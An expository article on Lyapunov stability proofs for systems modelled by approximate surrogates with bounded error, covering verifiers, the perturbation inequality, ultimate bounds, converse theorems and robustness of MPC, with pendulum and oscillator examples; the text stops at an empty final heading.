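# Proving Lyapunov stability from approximate models with bounded error

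## Lyapunov functions, regions of attraction and approximated components

Lyapunov stability analysis is a way to prove that a system returns to rest after a disturbance, without solving its equations of motion. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced it in his 1892 thesis. It uses a scalar function, comparable to energy, that decreases along every motion of the system. Control engineers apply it to aircraft guidance, robots, power grids and, increasingly, systems that contain neural networks. In that newer work, the proof often uses equations that only approximate those of the real system, such as a network fitted to measurements or a series cut off after a few terms. The proof applies to the real system only if someone has bounded the approximation error and shown that the proof still holds with an error that large.

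### Stability and the damped pendulum

The state of a system is a list of numbers, x, and the law of motion dx/dt = f(x) gives its rate of change. In discrete time, the law x+ = f(x) gives the next state instead. An equilibrium is a state that the law leaves unchanged. We can shift the coordinates to put the equilibrium at the origin, so that f(0) = 0.

The equilibrium is *stable* if for every radius r there is a radius s such that trajectories that start within s of the origin stay within r of it. It is *asymptotically stable* if trajectories that start nearby also converge to it, and *exponentially stable* if they converge at least as fast as some decaying exponential. The *region of attraction* is the set of initial states from which trajectories converge to the equilibrium.

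A pendulum with friction shows all of this. Let the rod have length l, the bob mass m, and the pivot a friction coefficient b. Write θ for the angle from the downward vertical, ω for the angular velocity and g for gravity. Then

dθ/dt = ω,  dω/dt = −(g/l) sin θ − (b/ml²) ω.

Hanging at rest (θ = 0, ω = 0) is an asymptotically stable equilibrium. Balancing upright (θ = π, ω = 0) is an unstable one. If θ counts full turns, a pendulum that starts fast enough swings over the top and comes to rest at θ = 2π or a larger multiple of 2π, so the region of attraction of θ = 0 is only part of the plane.

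Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, uses energy to prove that the pendulum's hanging position is stable, because the equation of motion has no practical closed-form solution. Measured from the lowest point, the energy is V = ½ml²ω² + mgl(1 − cos θ). Its rate of change along the motion is the Lie derivative ∇V(x)·f(x), which here equals −bω². The energy therefore never rises, and it falls whenever the pendulum is moving. At the top of a swing, ω is zero and the loss stops for an instant, until gravity sets the bob moving again. LaSalle's theorem makes this last step rigorous. If V never increases, a bounded trajectory converges to the largest set of states in which the system can remain forever with V constant. For the pendulum, that set contains only the equilibria.

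### Lyapunov's theorem and the sublevel-set argument

Lyapunov's theorem lets any function that behaves like energy take its place. Let D be an open region around the origin, f a continuous law of motion, and V a continuously differentiable function with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 everywhere else in D.

- If ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ 0 throughout D, the origin is stable.
- If ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0 at every x in D other than the origin, the origin is asymptotically stable.
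- If ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −αV(x) for some α > 0, then V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt) for as long as the trajectory stays in D.

In discrete time the difference V(f(x)) − V(x) takes the place of the Lie derivative.

The theorem guarantees convergence from states near the origin but does not specify how near. Sublevel sets of V can be used to find a specific region. For a number c > 0, let S be the set of states where V is at most c. Suppose that S is closed and bounded and lies entirely inside D, the region where the decrease of V has been checked. Then S is invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts in S cannot leave it. To leave, the trajectory would first have to enter the part of D outside S, where V exceeds c, but V does not increase along trajectories in D.

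If the decrease is strict, S also lies in the region of attraction. V decreases along the trajectory and is never negative, so it approaches some value v. If v were positive, the trajectory would stay in the part of S where V is at least v, which excludes a neighbourhood of the origin. This part is closed and bounded, and the Lie derivative is continuous and negative on it, so the derivative has a maximum −k there, with k > 0. V would then decrease by at least k per unit of time and eventually fall below v, which is a contradiction. Hence v = 0, and since the origin is the only state in S where V = 0, the trajectory converges to the origin.

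The condition that S lie inside D is easy to overlook. Take V = x₁² + 100x₂² and suppose V decreases everywhere in the square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1. A trajectory can start at (0.9, 0.5), where V is about 26, and leave the square at (1, 0.1), where V is 2. V decreases the whole way, but the check doesn't show what the trajectory does outside the square. Only sublevel sets with c < 1 fit inside the square, so the certified region is a thin ellipse that reaches less than 0.1 in the x₂ direction, although the check covered the whole square.

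*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the box by letting the sublevel set reach its sides, and adds the condition that f must not point outward where the two meet. In discrete time a state can jump over the boundary, so the paper instead requires that the next state of every point in the set lie in the box.

The pendulum's energy is 2mgl when it is upright and at rest. For every c < 2mgl, the sublevel set of the energy at level c has a closed piece around θ = 0 that stays within |θ| < π, so every trajectory that starts in that piece converges to the hanging position. The true region of attraction is larger, because friction also brings some swings that start with more than 2mgl to rest there.

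Energy is a flawed Lyapunov function when the model is inexact, because its *margin*, the amount by which the Lie derivative lies below zero, is bω², which vanishes at every state where the pendulum is momentarily at rest. LaSalle's theorem handles these states when the equations are exact, but it provides no margin there to offset a model error. When Tedrake used an optimizer to search for a Lyapunov function for the same pendulum, the result looked much like the energy, with small extra terms that made LaSalle's theorem unnecessary and that matter a good deal when the model is approximate.

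### What may be approximate

The most common approximation is in the dynamics, where a *surrogate* f̂ replaces the true f. For example, a pendulum model might replace sin θ with θ − θ³/6, which has an error of at most |θ|⁵/120. This is less than 0.01 for angles up to one radian. At θ = π, however, the cubic is off by about 2, and the surrogate's upright equilibrium is at θ = √6, about 2.45, instead of at π. A correct stability proof for the truncated equation could therefore still describe the wrong region of attraction for the pendulum. The remainder formula bounds the error of a truncated series, but there is no such formula for a network fitted to data.

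A controller inside the dynamics can be a second source of error. If the law of motion is dx/dt = F(x, u) and the controller sets u = k(x), then the system to analyse is dx/dt = f(x), where f(x) = F(x, k(x)). A neural network used as k is not in itself an approximation if the machine runs exactly the network analysed in the proof. An error can arise when the two differ, for instance when the proof concerns a large network and the machine runs a compressed copy. On a pendulum with a motor at the pivot, a torque error e changes the angular acceleration by e/(ml²), and the proof must treat this like any other error in f.

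A learned V, by contrast, needs no error bound against an ideal, because any function that meets the conditions of the theorem will do. Tedrake points out that a system with one Lyapunov function usually has many others close by. The inequality itself still has to be checked, and the computer arithmetic used for this is the last approximate component, since rounding and solver tolerances can make a false inequality pass.

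### Average error and worst-case error

Training a surrogate usually reduces its average error over a set of samples, but the Lyapunov argument depends on the error at every state a trajectory may pass through. A large error at one state can be enough to stop a trajectory. Let the surrogate be f̂(x) = −x on the interval from −1 to 1, with V = x², which decreases along the surrogate's trajectories everywhere except at zero. Let the true f equal f̂ except for an added triangular spike of height 0.6 between 0.499 and 0.501. The average error over the interval is only 0.0003, but at x = 0.5 the true rate of change is −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1, so every trajectory that starts to the right of the spike gets stuck just above 0.5. Narrowing the spike without lowering it can make the average error arbitrarily small, but these trajectories still never reach the origin.

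Fitted networks also show gaps of this kind, though less extreme ones. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 uniformly spread samples of a wavy function of one variable. Its mean absolute error was 0.0028, and its largest error was 0.19, nearly seventy times the mean. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, examined a network that predicts the next fifty states of a simple quadratic system. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which is a root-mean-square error of about 0.045. An exhaustive search certified 99.03% of the domain and found 29 states where the error exceeded the tolerance of 0.1. Errors of that size are not surprising given the validation error, but it could not have been used to locate them.

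The proof needs an *error bound* ε with ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ε at every x in the domain. The true system is then the surrogate plus an unknown disturbance, dx/dt = f̂(x) + d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε. As Mathiesen and colleagues note, every trajectory of the true system is then also a trajectory of the disturbed surrogate. The surrogate must remain stable under the worst such disturbance, which can be checked by comparing ε with the margin. The bound may also vary from state to state.

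Taking more samples is not, by itself, a practical way to guarantee the error bound ε. Berner and colleagues proved that if a function is known only to be computed exactly by some neural network of a given size and weight bound, the number of samples needed to guarantee a given worst-case error grows exponentially with the input dimension and the network's depth. For 15 inputs, 7 layers, weights of at most 2 and an accuracy of 1/1024, that number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the universe. The result holds for any learning algorithm, even one that chooses its samples adaptively. It does not apply when more is known about the function, and stability proofs most often use a limit on the function's steepness.

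The *Lipschitz constant* of a function on a domain is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input, that is, the smallest L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y in the domain.

For a differentiable function on a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant L is the largest norm of its matrix of first derivatives there, and any larger number is also a valid Lipschitz bound. The pendulum's gravity term (g/l) sin θ has Lipschitz constant g/l, about 9.8 per second squared for a one-metre rod. In the spike example, the error rises by 0.6 over a distance of 0.001, so its Lipschitz constant is 600. If we knew that the error changed at a rate of at most 10, we could rule out the spike from a few hundred evenly spaced samples.

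An upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L has to come from knowledge beyond the samples, because the steepest slope between two samples gives only a lower bound. *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis* (2025) treats f as a black box and assumes that a Lipschitz bound for f and an upper bound on the norm of ∇V are given, so its conclusions depend on both bounds being correct. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) criticizes earlier verification work for assuming a Lipschitz constant that nobody computed in practice.

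### Three families of verifier

A *verifier* is a program that proves an inequality at every point of a domain or reports a possible counterexample. If the inequality contains f̂ and no error term, a successful run proves it only for f̂.

**Sum-of-squares programming** proves that a polynomial is nonnegative by writing it as a sum of squares. For example, Parrilo and Lall (2003), in *Sum of Squares*, rewrite 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴ as ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)². Finding the squares amounts to finding a matrix Q without negative eigenvalues such that p(x) = z(x)ᵀQz(x), where z(x) is a list of monomials. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization, does this efficiently. To prove decrease only where V ≤ c, one looks for a multiplier λ(x), itself a sum of squares, that makes −∇V·f + λ(V − c) a sum of squares. For dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x² and c = 1, choosing λ = 2x² makes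 the whole expression zero, which proves that V does not increase for |x| ≤ 1. Papachristodoulou and Prajna (2002), in *On the Construction of Lyapunov Functions using the Sum of Squares Decomposition*, showed that the method also works for some systems that are not polynomial. For the pendulum, one treats sin θ and cos θ as two variables whose squares sum to 1, so no truncation is necessary. A decomposition proves the inequality, up to rounding in the solver, but failure to find one is inconclusive, because outside a few cases some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, as Hilbert showed in 1888, and some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

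**Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers** look for values that make a logical formula true. The formulas are built from inequalities, and the functions in them may include sines and exponentials. To prove that V decreases along trajectories, one gives the solver the negation, "there is a state in D, at least a distance r from the origin, where ∇V·f ≥ 0". No algorithm can decide every such formula once sines may occur, so Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals*, settle for two answers, one of which an algorithm can always reach on bounded domains. "Unsat" means that no counterexample exists, so ∇V·f < 0 everywhere in the region. "δ-sat" means that a counterexample exists after numerical changes of at most δ to the formula, so the original condition may fail or may only come close to failing. The solver dReal works this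 way, and *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014) adds that it can output a logical proof for a separate program to check. These solvers can be slow. When Mathiesen and colleagues used dReal to check the error bounds of ten surrogates with three layers of 64 neurons, it reached the one-hour limit on eight. Their own method, which uses local linear models of f, took less than 100 seconds on each.

**Branch-and-bound with neural-network bound propagation** takes as input a *computation graph*, meaning a function written as a chain of elementary operations, and a box of inputs. The leading program is α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues describe for control engineers. To prove F(x) > 0 on a box, it bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by straight lines. For example, the ReLU operation max(0, z) lies below the line through its two end values on any interval. The program works back from the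 output to the input, combining these lines into a single linear function that never exceeds F on the box. The minimum of this linear function over the box is easy to compute, and if it is positive, this proves F(x) > 0 on the box. If not, the program cuts the box in two and tries again, since the lines fit better on smaller boxes. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once. F may combine the dynamics, the controller and V, and for continuous time the program extends the graph to include ∇V.

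Because the input must be a box, Li and colleagues encode the sublevel set by requiring that, at each state in the box, either V decreases fast enough or V(x) > c. In continuous time they also leave out a small core around the origin, where V and its Lie derivative both go to zero and bounds of this kind cannot separate them from zero. They therefore prove that trajectories enter the core and stay there. The program returns "verified", "falsified" with a concrete violating state, or "unknown". "Unknown" means that time ran out before the boxes were small enough, and is not evidence for or against stability.

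## How an error bound enters the stability proof

A verifier can prove that V decreases along the surrogate f̂. To carry this over to the true system f, start from an identity:

∇V(x)·f(x) = ∇V(x)·f̂(x) + ∇V(x)·(f(x) − f̂(x)).

The left side is the Lie derivative along the true system. The verifier can compute the first term on the right. Nobody can compute the second, because f is unknown, but the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits it: the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. If ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖ ≤ ε, then

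∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ ∇V(x)·f̂(x) + ‖∇V(x)‖ε.

Wherever the right side is negative, V decreases along the true system and every other system within ε of the surrogate. This requires the margin to exceed ‖∇V(x)‖ε. A verifier can check this condition directly because the right side contains only known quantities. The sublevel-set argument then applies to f unchanged, as long as the error bound holds on the whole sublevel set.

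Dividing by the length of the gradient gives the condition a geometric meaning:

−∇V(x)·f̂(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖ > ε.

The left side is the speed at which the surrogate's state crosses the level surface of V inwards, measured perpendicular to the surface. An error smaller than this speed cannot turn the motion outwards. The quotient is a better measure of robustness than the margin alone, because multiplying V by 100 multiplies both the margin and the gradient by 100 and leaves the tolerable error unchanged.

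Some proofs replace ‖∇V(x)‖ by its maximum M over the domain and require ∇V·f̂ < −Mε. This condition is simpler to check but can be much more restrictive. For example, if f̂(x) = −x and V(x) = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, with ε = 0.01, the pointwise condition is 2x² > 2|x|ε, which holds for |x| > 0.01. With M = 2, the condition becomes 2x² > 0.02, which holds only for |x| > 0.1.

### Other norms, single components and controllers

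The error bound may come in a different norm. If a program bounds each component of the error separately by ε, the result is a bound in the maximum norm, the largest absolute value of any component. The matching inequality uses the 1-norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its components:

∇V·f ≤ ∇V·f̂ + ‖∇V‖₁ε.

In general, the gradient must be measured in the *dual* of the norm that bounds the error. The dual norm of ∇V is the largest value of ∇V·d over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ 1. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, but combining a maximum-norm error bound with the Euclidean length of the gradient makes the proof invalid. For example, if ∇V = (1, 1), an error of (ε, ε) raises the Lie derivative by 2ε, while the mismatched formula allows for only about 1.41ε.

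When the components have different bounds, |fᵢ − f̂ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ, the error term is the sum of |∂V/∂xᵢ|εᵢ. This form suits mechanical systems, where half of the equations are exact by definition. In the pendulum, dθ/dt = ω has no error, so the error term is |∂V/∂ω| times the bound on the acceleration error. The bounds may also vary with the state, as the remainder bound for the truncated sine does.

An error in the controller reaches the state through the actuators. Suppose the dynamics are dx/dt = a(x) + B(x)u, where the input matrix B(x) converts control inputs into rates of change. If the proof concerns the controller k̂, the machine runs k, and ‖k(x) − k̂(x)‖ ≤ ε_u, then f − f̂ = B(k − k̂) and

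∇V·f ≤ ∇V·f̂ + ‖B(x)ᵀ∇V‖ε_u.

The error term excludes directions that the actuators cannot affect. For a pendulum with a motor at the pivot and the energy as V, the error term is |ω|ε_u, where ω is the angular velocity and ε_u bounds the torque error. This is the greatest power that the torque error can add to the pendulum. If the input enters nonlinearly, as in dx/dt = F(x, u), one can use ‖∇V‖L_uε_u instead, where L_u is a Lipschitz constant of F with respect to u.

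### The inequality in discrete time

In discrete time the error moves the next state, and the question is how much V can change over that distance. If L_V is a Lipschitz constant of V, then

V(f(x)) − V(x) ≤ V(f̂(x)) − V(x) + L_Vε.

The Lipschitz constant L_V must hold on a set that contains both the predicted and the true next state. The true state can lie up to ε outside the region the surrogate maps into. For V = xᵀPx on a ball of radius R, L_V = 2λmax(P)R, where λmax(P) is the largest eigenvalue of P.

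A quadratic V gets steeper with distance, so its square root is often more convenient. W = √(xᵀPx) is itself a norm and has the Lipschitz constant √λmax(P) everywhere. If the surrogate shrinks W by a factor ρ < 1 at each step, then after k steps of the true system

W(x_k) ≤ ρᵏW(x₀) + √λmax(P) ε(1 + ρ + ρ² + …) = ρᵏW(x₀) + √λmax(P) ε/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, an infinite series of errors adds up to at most ten times the effect of one. Without contraction (ρ = 1), the sum would grow without limit. *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch* (2026) uses this effect for controllers that optimize over a prediction horizon on a surrogate model and then run on the true plant. In its proof, stability counteracts the accumulation of model error over time, which gives robustness bounds that hold for every horizon length.

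The same balance appears when a computer controls a continuous-time machine at intervals of length T. The exact discrete-time model requires solving the differential equation, so engineers usually work with an approximation such as Euler's method, x+ = x + Tf(x). For smooth dynamics, one Euler step has an error of order T². The contraction 1 − ρ per step is of order T, so the accumulated error is of order T and shrinks with the sampling interval. *Characterization of semiglobal stability properties for discrete-time models* (2018) describes general results of this form, in which the mismatch can be bounded without the exact model and stability carries over "in a practical sense" for all sufficiently short sampling periods.

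### Why a constant bound cannot prove asymptotic stability

V has its minimum at the equilibrium, so its gradient and the margin are both zero there. Close to the equilibrium, the margin shrinks to zero faster than the error term. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of f̂. Since f̂(0) = 0, the surrogate's speed is at most L‖x‖, and its inward speed across the level surfaces of V cannot be larger. The condition from the start of this section therefore fails wherever ‖x‖ ≤ ε/L, for every choice of V.

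The proof fails near the origin because a bounded model error can move the true equilibrium. Let the model be f̂(x) = −x and the true system be f(x) = −x + ε, with ε > 0, so that the error is ε everywhere. The true trajectories are x(t) = ε + (x(0) − ε)e^(−t), which converge to the equilibrium at ε instead of the origin. With V = x², the inequality guarantees decrease only for |x| > ε. This threshold cannot be lowered, because V increases along the true trajectories when 0 < x < ε.

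Knowing that the equilibrium has stayed at the origin does not help much. Let f(x) = x for |x| ≤ ε/2, f(x) = −x + ε for x > ε/2, and f(x) = −x − ε for x < −ε/2. This function is continuous, is zero at the origin, and never differs from −x by more than ε. Yet the origin is an unstable equilibrium of ẋ = f(x), and trajectories that start near it converge to ε or −ε. To rule this out, the error bound must shrink as x approaches the equilibrium. The textbook *Nonlinear Systems, 3rd edition* therefore treats vanishing and nonvanishing perturbations separately.

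A constant bound lets us prove *practical stability*, which means that trajectories enter a small neighbourhood of the origin and stay there. Control engineers also call the trajectories *uniformly ultimately bounded*, with an *ultimate bound* b, if for every starting distance up to some limit there is a time after which ‖x(t)‖ ≤ b. They sometimes choose to accept this. For example, the textbook *Systems and Control* describes controllers that switch abruptly between two values, which can excite vibrations in the machine. Smoothing the switch in a thin layer avoids this, but the resulting system may be only ultimately bounded instead of asymptotically stable.

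Theorems about learned dynamics have the same gap near the origin. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) trains one network to approximate the dynamics and a second to serve as the Lyapunov function V, then checks V with an SMT solver. It proves that such a V can satisfy the Lyapunov conditions for the actual dynamics outside a small ball around the origin. Inside the ball, the paper assumes a quadratic Lyapunov function.

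### The ultimate bound for a quadratic Lyapunov function

Let the surrogate be linear, f̂(x) = Ax, and let V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is symmetric and positive definite. If P solves the Lyapunov equation AᵀP + PA = −Q, the Lie derivative of V along the surrogate is −xᵀQx. *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method* (Kellett, 2015) reports that Lyapunov proved such a P exists for every positive definite Q if and only if the linear system is asymptotically stable.

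Since ∇V = 2Px, the perturbation inequality becomes

∇V·f ≤ −λmin(Q)‖x‖² + 2λmax(P)‖x‖ε,

where λmin and λmax are the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The right side is negative for

‖x‖ > r, with r = 2λmax(P)ε/λmin(Q).

It would be wrong to conclude that trajectories settle within r of the origin. V decreases outside the ball of radius r, but the level surfaces of V are ellipsoids, and a trajectory can leave the ball along the short axis of an ellipsoid and travel around to its long axis without V rising outside the ball. The set that traps trajectories is the smallest sublevel set that contains the whole ball. On the ball V is at most c = λmax(P)r², and since V ≥ λmin(P)‖x‖², the states with V ≤ c lie within

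b = r√(λmax(P)/λmin(P))

of the origin. For any level slightly above c, the Lie derivative is negative and bounded away from zero on the closed, bounded set between that level and the starting level. V therefore reaches the lower level in finite time and remains below it, which makes any number larger than b an ultimate bound. The more elongated the ellipsoids, the larger the gap between r and b.

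A damped oscillator, such as a mass on a spring with friction, provides numbers. Its surrogate is

dx₁/dt = x₂,  dx₂/dt = −x₁ − x₂,

with position x₁ and velocity x₂. For Q = I, the identity matrix, the solution of the Lyapunov equation is P = [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1]], so V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂². The eigenvalues of P are 1.809 and 0.691. Hence V decreases at all distances greater than r = 2 × 1.809ε = 3.618ε, and trajectories settle within b = 3.618ε × √(1.809/0.691) = 5.854ε. Working with √V also gives the speed:

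‖x(t)‖ ≤ 1.618‖x(0)‖e^(−0.276t) + 5.854ε.

The effect of the starting point decays exponentially, but the effect of the model error remains. In *Continuous Data Assimilation with Learned Surrogate Dynamics*, Li and Sanz-Alonso (2026) derive an estimate of the same form for a different task, tracking a real system with a learned model and partial measurements. The difference between the model's state and the true state shrinks exponentially to a level that depends on the learned model's error and the measurement noise.

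If the error bound holds only on the unit disc, the trapping set has to fit inside the disc. The largest sublevel set that fits is V ≤ 0.691, and it contains the smallest sublevel set around the ball of radius r only if ε < 0.171. For larger errors, this V gives no result. For ε = 0.05, every trajectory that starts within 0.618 of the origin stays in the disc and settles to within 0.293 of the origin.

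The equation dx₁/dt = x₂ is exact in a mechanical system, so the componentwise form can be used. The derivative it needs satisfies |∂V/∂x₂| = |x₁ + 2x₂| ≤ √5‖x‖. If only the second component has an error, of at most ε, then V decreases when ‖x‖ exceeds 2.236ε instead of 3.618ε, and the ultimate bound falls to 3.618ε. This improvement requires no extra data or computation.

Even this bound overestimates the worst position by a factor of nearly two. The trapping set reaches 2.69ε in the position x₁. A constant error of ε in the second component moves the equilibrium to x₁ = ε. The worst error pushes in the direction of motion at every moment and sustains an oscillation with an amplitude of about 1.39ε.

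That swing also shows that trajectories in the trapping set need not come to rest. If the true system's solutions are unique, it has an equilibrium in the set by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, because the set is convex and no trajectory leaves it. Whether that equilibrium is stable depends on more than ε. *Total stability and integral action for discrete-time nonlinear systems* (2022) examines when an equilibrium of a discrete-time model implies that the perturbed system also has one, and when the stability guarantee carries over to it.

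The ultimate bound is proportional to ε only because the surrogate's restoring term is proportional to the state's distance from the origin. For f̂(x) = −x³, the restoring term is much weaker near the origin. Adding a constant error ε moves the equilibrium to the cube root of ε, so an error of 0.001 produces an offset of 0.1.

### Converse theorems and the tolerance of stable systems

The perturbation inequality requires a V with a positive margin. The approach works in general only if every asymptotically stable system has such a V. Theorems that prove a stable system has a Lyapunov function are called *converse theorems*.

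José Luis Massera proved the first one for asymptotic stability of nonlinear systems in 1949. Let φ(τ, x) be the state at time τ of the trajectory that starts at x. Massera's function is

V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(‖φ(τ, x)‖) dτ,

where α is a suitable increasing function that makes the integral finite. V(x) adds up a measure of distance over the whole future of the trajectory. As the state moves along, the beginning of that future drops out of the integral, so V decreases at the rate α(‖x‖), which is positive everywhere except at the origin. For the damped oscillator with α(s) = s², the integral is the quadratic function used above.

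Massera assumed a continuously differentiable f. According to Kellett, Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil showed almost simultaneously in the mid-1950s that continuity suffices, and that V can then be infinitely differentiable. This settles the question for continuous time. If f is continuous and the origin is asymptotically stable, there is a smooth V with ∇V·f < 0 away from the origin, and by the perturbation inequality every system whose distance from f is less than

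−∇V(x)·f(x) / ‖∇V(x)‖

at each x shares this V and is asymptotically stable too. So every such system tolerates some error. The tolerance is a function of the state that falls to zero at the equilibrium, as it must. On a closed, bounded set in the region of attraction that leaves out a neighbourhood of the origin, it has a positive minimum, so a small enough constant ε always yields practical stability.

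Asymptotic stability is essential here. Without friction, the oscillator is stable but not asymptotically stable, because it swings forever with the same amplitude. An error of γx₂ in the acceleration then makes the swings grow for any γ > 0, however small.

Lin, Sontag and Wang extended the theory in 1996 to systems dx/dt = f(x, d) in which d may vary arbitrarily over time within a closed, bounded set. As Teel and Praly summarize the result in *A smooth Lyapunov function from a class-KL estimate* (2000), if f is locally Lipschitz in x and all trajectories converge uniformly to the equilibrium for every d, then a single smooth V decreases for every d. We can apply this to the surrogate with an error, dx/dt = f̂(x) + ε(x)d, where ‖d‖ ≤ 1 and the bound ε(x) is zero at the origin. The largest Lie derivative over all d is ∇V·f̂ + ‖∇V‖ε(x), the right side of the perturbation inequality. If the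 system is stable under every disturbance within the bound, some V therefore passes the test, so using Cauchy–Schwarz does not make the test too strict, though in practice the test can still fail if V is poorly chosen.

Teel and Praly allow a set of possible velocities at each state, and they enlarge it by adding the velocities possible at nearby states and a small extra velocity in any direction. They proved that a smooth Lyapunov function exists if and only if the system remains stable under some enlargement of this kind. The result covers errors in the measured state as well as errors in the model. Locally Lipschitz dynamics are sufficient for the system to remain stable under some such enlargement. The most general notion of stability in their paper measures the start and the later course of a trajectory with two different functions. They left open whether a system that is stable in this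 sense always remains so under some enlargement, and Kellett still listed the question as open in 2015.

None of this provides a V that can be used in computation, because Massera's integral requires knowing the system's trajectories, which Lyapunov's method is meant to make unnecessary. Kellett compares converse theorems to Shannon's theorem on noisy communication channels, which proves that good codes exist without showing how to construct them.

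### Discontinuous systems that tolerate no error

In discrete time, asymptotic stability also implies a smooth V and some tolerance for error if f is continuous. A discontinuous f can be stable with no tolerance. For example, suppose a system in the plane sends every state with x₁ ≠ 0 to (0, ‖x‖) and every state with x₁ = 0 to the origin. It reaches the origin in at most two steps, and the distance from the origin never increases on the way. If an error of (δ, 0) is added to each step, a state that starts off the line x₁ = 0 never lands on it. After k steps its squared distance from the origin is ‖x(0)‖² + kδ², which grows without limit for every δ > 0. The distance also grows without limit under the error (δ‖x‖, 0), which vanishes at the origin, because each step multiplies the distance by √(1 + δ²).

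The exact system has a Lyapunov function V, defined as V = ‖x‖ on the line x₁ = 0 and V = 2‖x‖ elsewhere. V halves at the first step and falls to zero at the second. But V jumps at the line, where every step lands, so it has no Lipschitz constant and the discrete-time inequality does not apply.

Such discontinuities occur in *model predictive control* (MPC). At each step, an MPC controller uses a model to find the sequence of inputs that minimizes a cost over the next N steps, applies the first input, then repeats from the new state. The minimum cost, as a function of the current state, usually serves as V. A small change in the state can make a different plan optimal or the old plan infeasible, so the control law, and sometimes V, can be discontinuous. *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (Grimm, Tuna and colleagues, 2004) constructs MPC systems that are asymptotically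 stable when the model is exact but lose stability under arbitrarily small disturbances. The conference version, *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003), attributes the danger to constraints on the state, and to short planning horizons combined with a constraint on the plan's final state.

These are constructed examples, and they cannot occur when V is continuous. On a bounded set, a small error in the next state changes a continuous V only slightly, so it cannot cancel the decrease except near the origin. *Further Input-to-State Stability Subtleties for Discrete-Time Systems* (Lazar, Heemels and Teel, 2013) establishes such a link between continuous Lyapunov functions and robustness on closed, bounded sets, for errors in both the state that enters f and the state that comes out.

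A discontinuous V doesn't imply fragility either. *Inherent robustness of discontinuous MPC* (Allan and Rawlings, 2018) analyses the system x₁+ = x₁ + u, x₂+ = x₂ + u³, with a controller that must plan to reach the origin in three moves. From a state on the curve x₂ = x₁³/9, the optimal plan is three equal moves of −x₁/3. On one side of the curve no similar plan exists, so the optimal cost jumps. However, the first move always takes the state into the set from which two moves can reach the origin. That set touches the curve only at the origin, and its distance from the curve grows with the size of the state. A small enough disturbance therefore cannot push the state across the curve, and Allan and Rawlings proved that the controller is robust.

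Even the basic Lyapunov theorem can fail when the dynamics are discontinuous. Let x+ = (x + 1)/2 for x > 1 and x+ = x/2 otherwise. The function V = |x| decreases strictly at every state except the origin, yet a trajectory that starts at 2 converges to 1. *Lyapunov functions, stability and input-to-state stability subtleties for discrete-time discontinuous systems* gives simple examples of why Lyapunov's classical method is "precarious" for such systems and needs a slightly stronger condition. Requiring V to fall at each step by at least α(‖x‖) is enough, where α is a continuous increasing function that is zero only at zero. The example violates this requirement because the decrease approaches zero as x approaches 1 from above. Networks built from standard activation functions are continuous, so the problem arises mainly with switching, rounded control signals and online optimization.

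### Why a failed inequality does not show instability

If the inequality fails at a state x, an error of size ε along the gradient would stop V from decreasing there, but the true system may not have this error. For example, let V(x) = x², f̂(x) = −x and f(x) = −2x on the interval from −1 to 1. The error reaches 1 at the ends, so the smallest valid constant is ε = 1. The bound −2x² + 2|x| is then nonnegative on the whole interval and can't prove stability, although the true system converges twice as fast as the surrogate. The bound is inconclusive because ε measures only the size of the error, which in this case points toward the origin and speeds up convergence.

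The proof may also fail because of the choice of V. With a torque error of up to ε_u, the energy of the pendulum changes at a rate of at most −bω² + |ω|ε_u, which is negative only for |ω| > ε_u/b. The remaining slow states span all angles, including the upright position, so no sublevel set around the hanging position contains them, and the energy yields no ultimate bound however small ε_u is. Yet a small constant torque only shifts the resting position slightly, and a V with the extra terms that Tedrake's optimizer found has enough margin to prove practical stability.

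Finally, V may rise for a while along a trajectory that converges. Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, train a network to imitate a slower controller and allow for such rises by testing two steps together:

τV(x_{k+2}) + V(x_{k+1}) − (1 + τ)V(x_k) ≤ −S(x_k),

where S is positive away from the equilibrium and τ ≥ 0. V may increase in one step if it falls enough over two. Without noise, the condition is equivalent to an ordinary one-step decrease of a different function, (1 + τ)V(x) + τV(f(x)), so a function that fails Lyapunov's test can be the raw material for one that passes. With bounded measurement noise and a constant violation c of the condition, the paper proves a form of practical stability.

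What to change depends on where the inequality fails. Within ε/L of the origin, no V can satisfy it with a constant error bound. Farther out, a different V, a componentwise bound or a more accurate surrogate may make it hold. Proving instability requires a separate argument, such as showing that the matrix of first derivatives of f at the equilibrium has an eigenvalue with positive real part. This test requires more information about the true system than ε provides, because a bound on the error in the values of f does not bound the error in its derivatives.

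## Errors near the equilibrium

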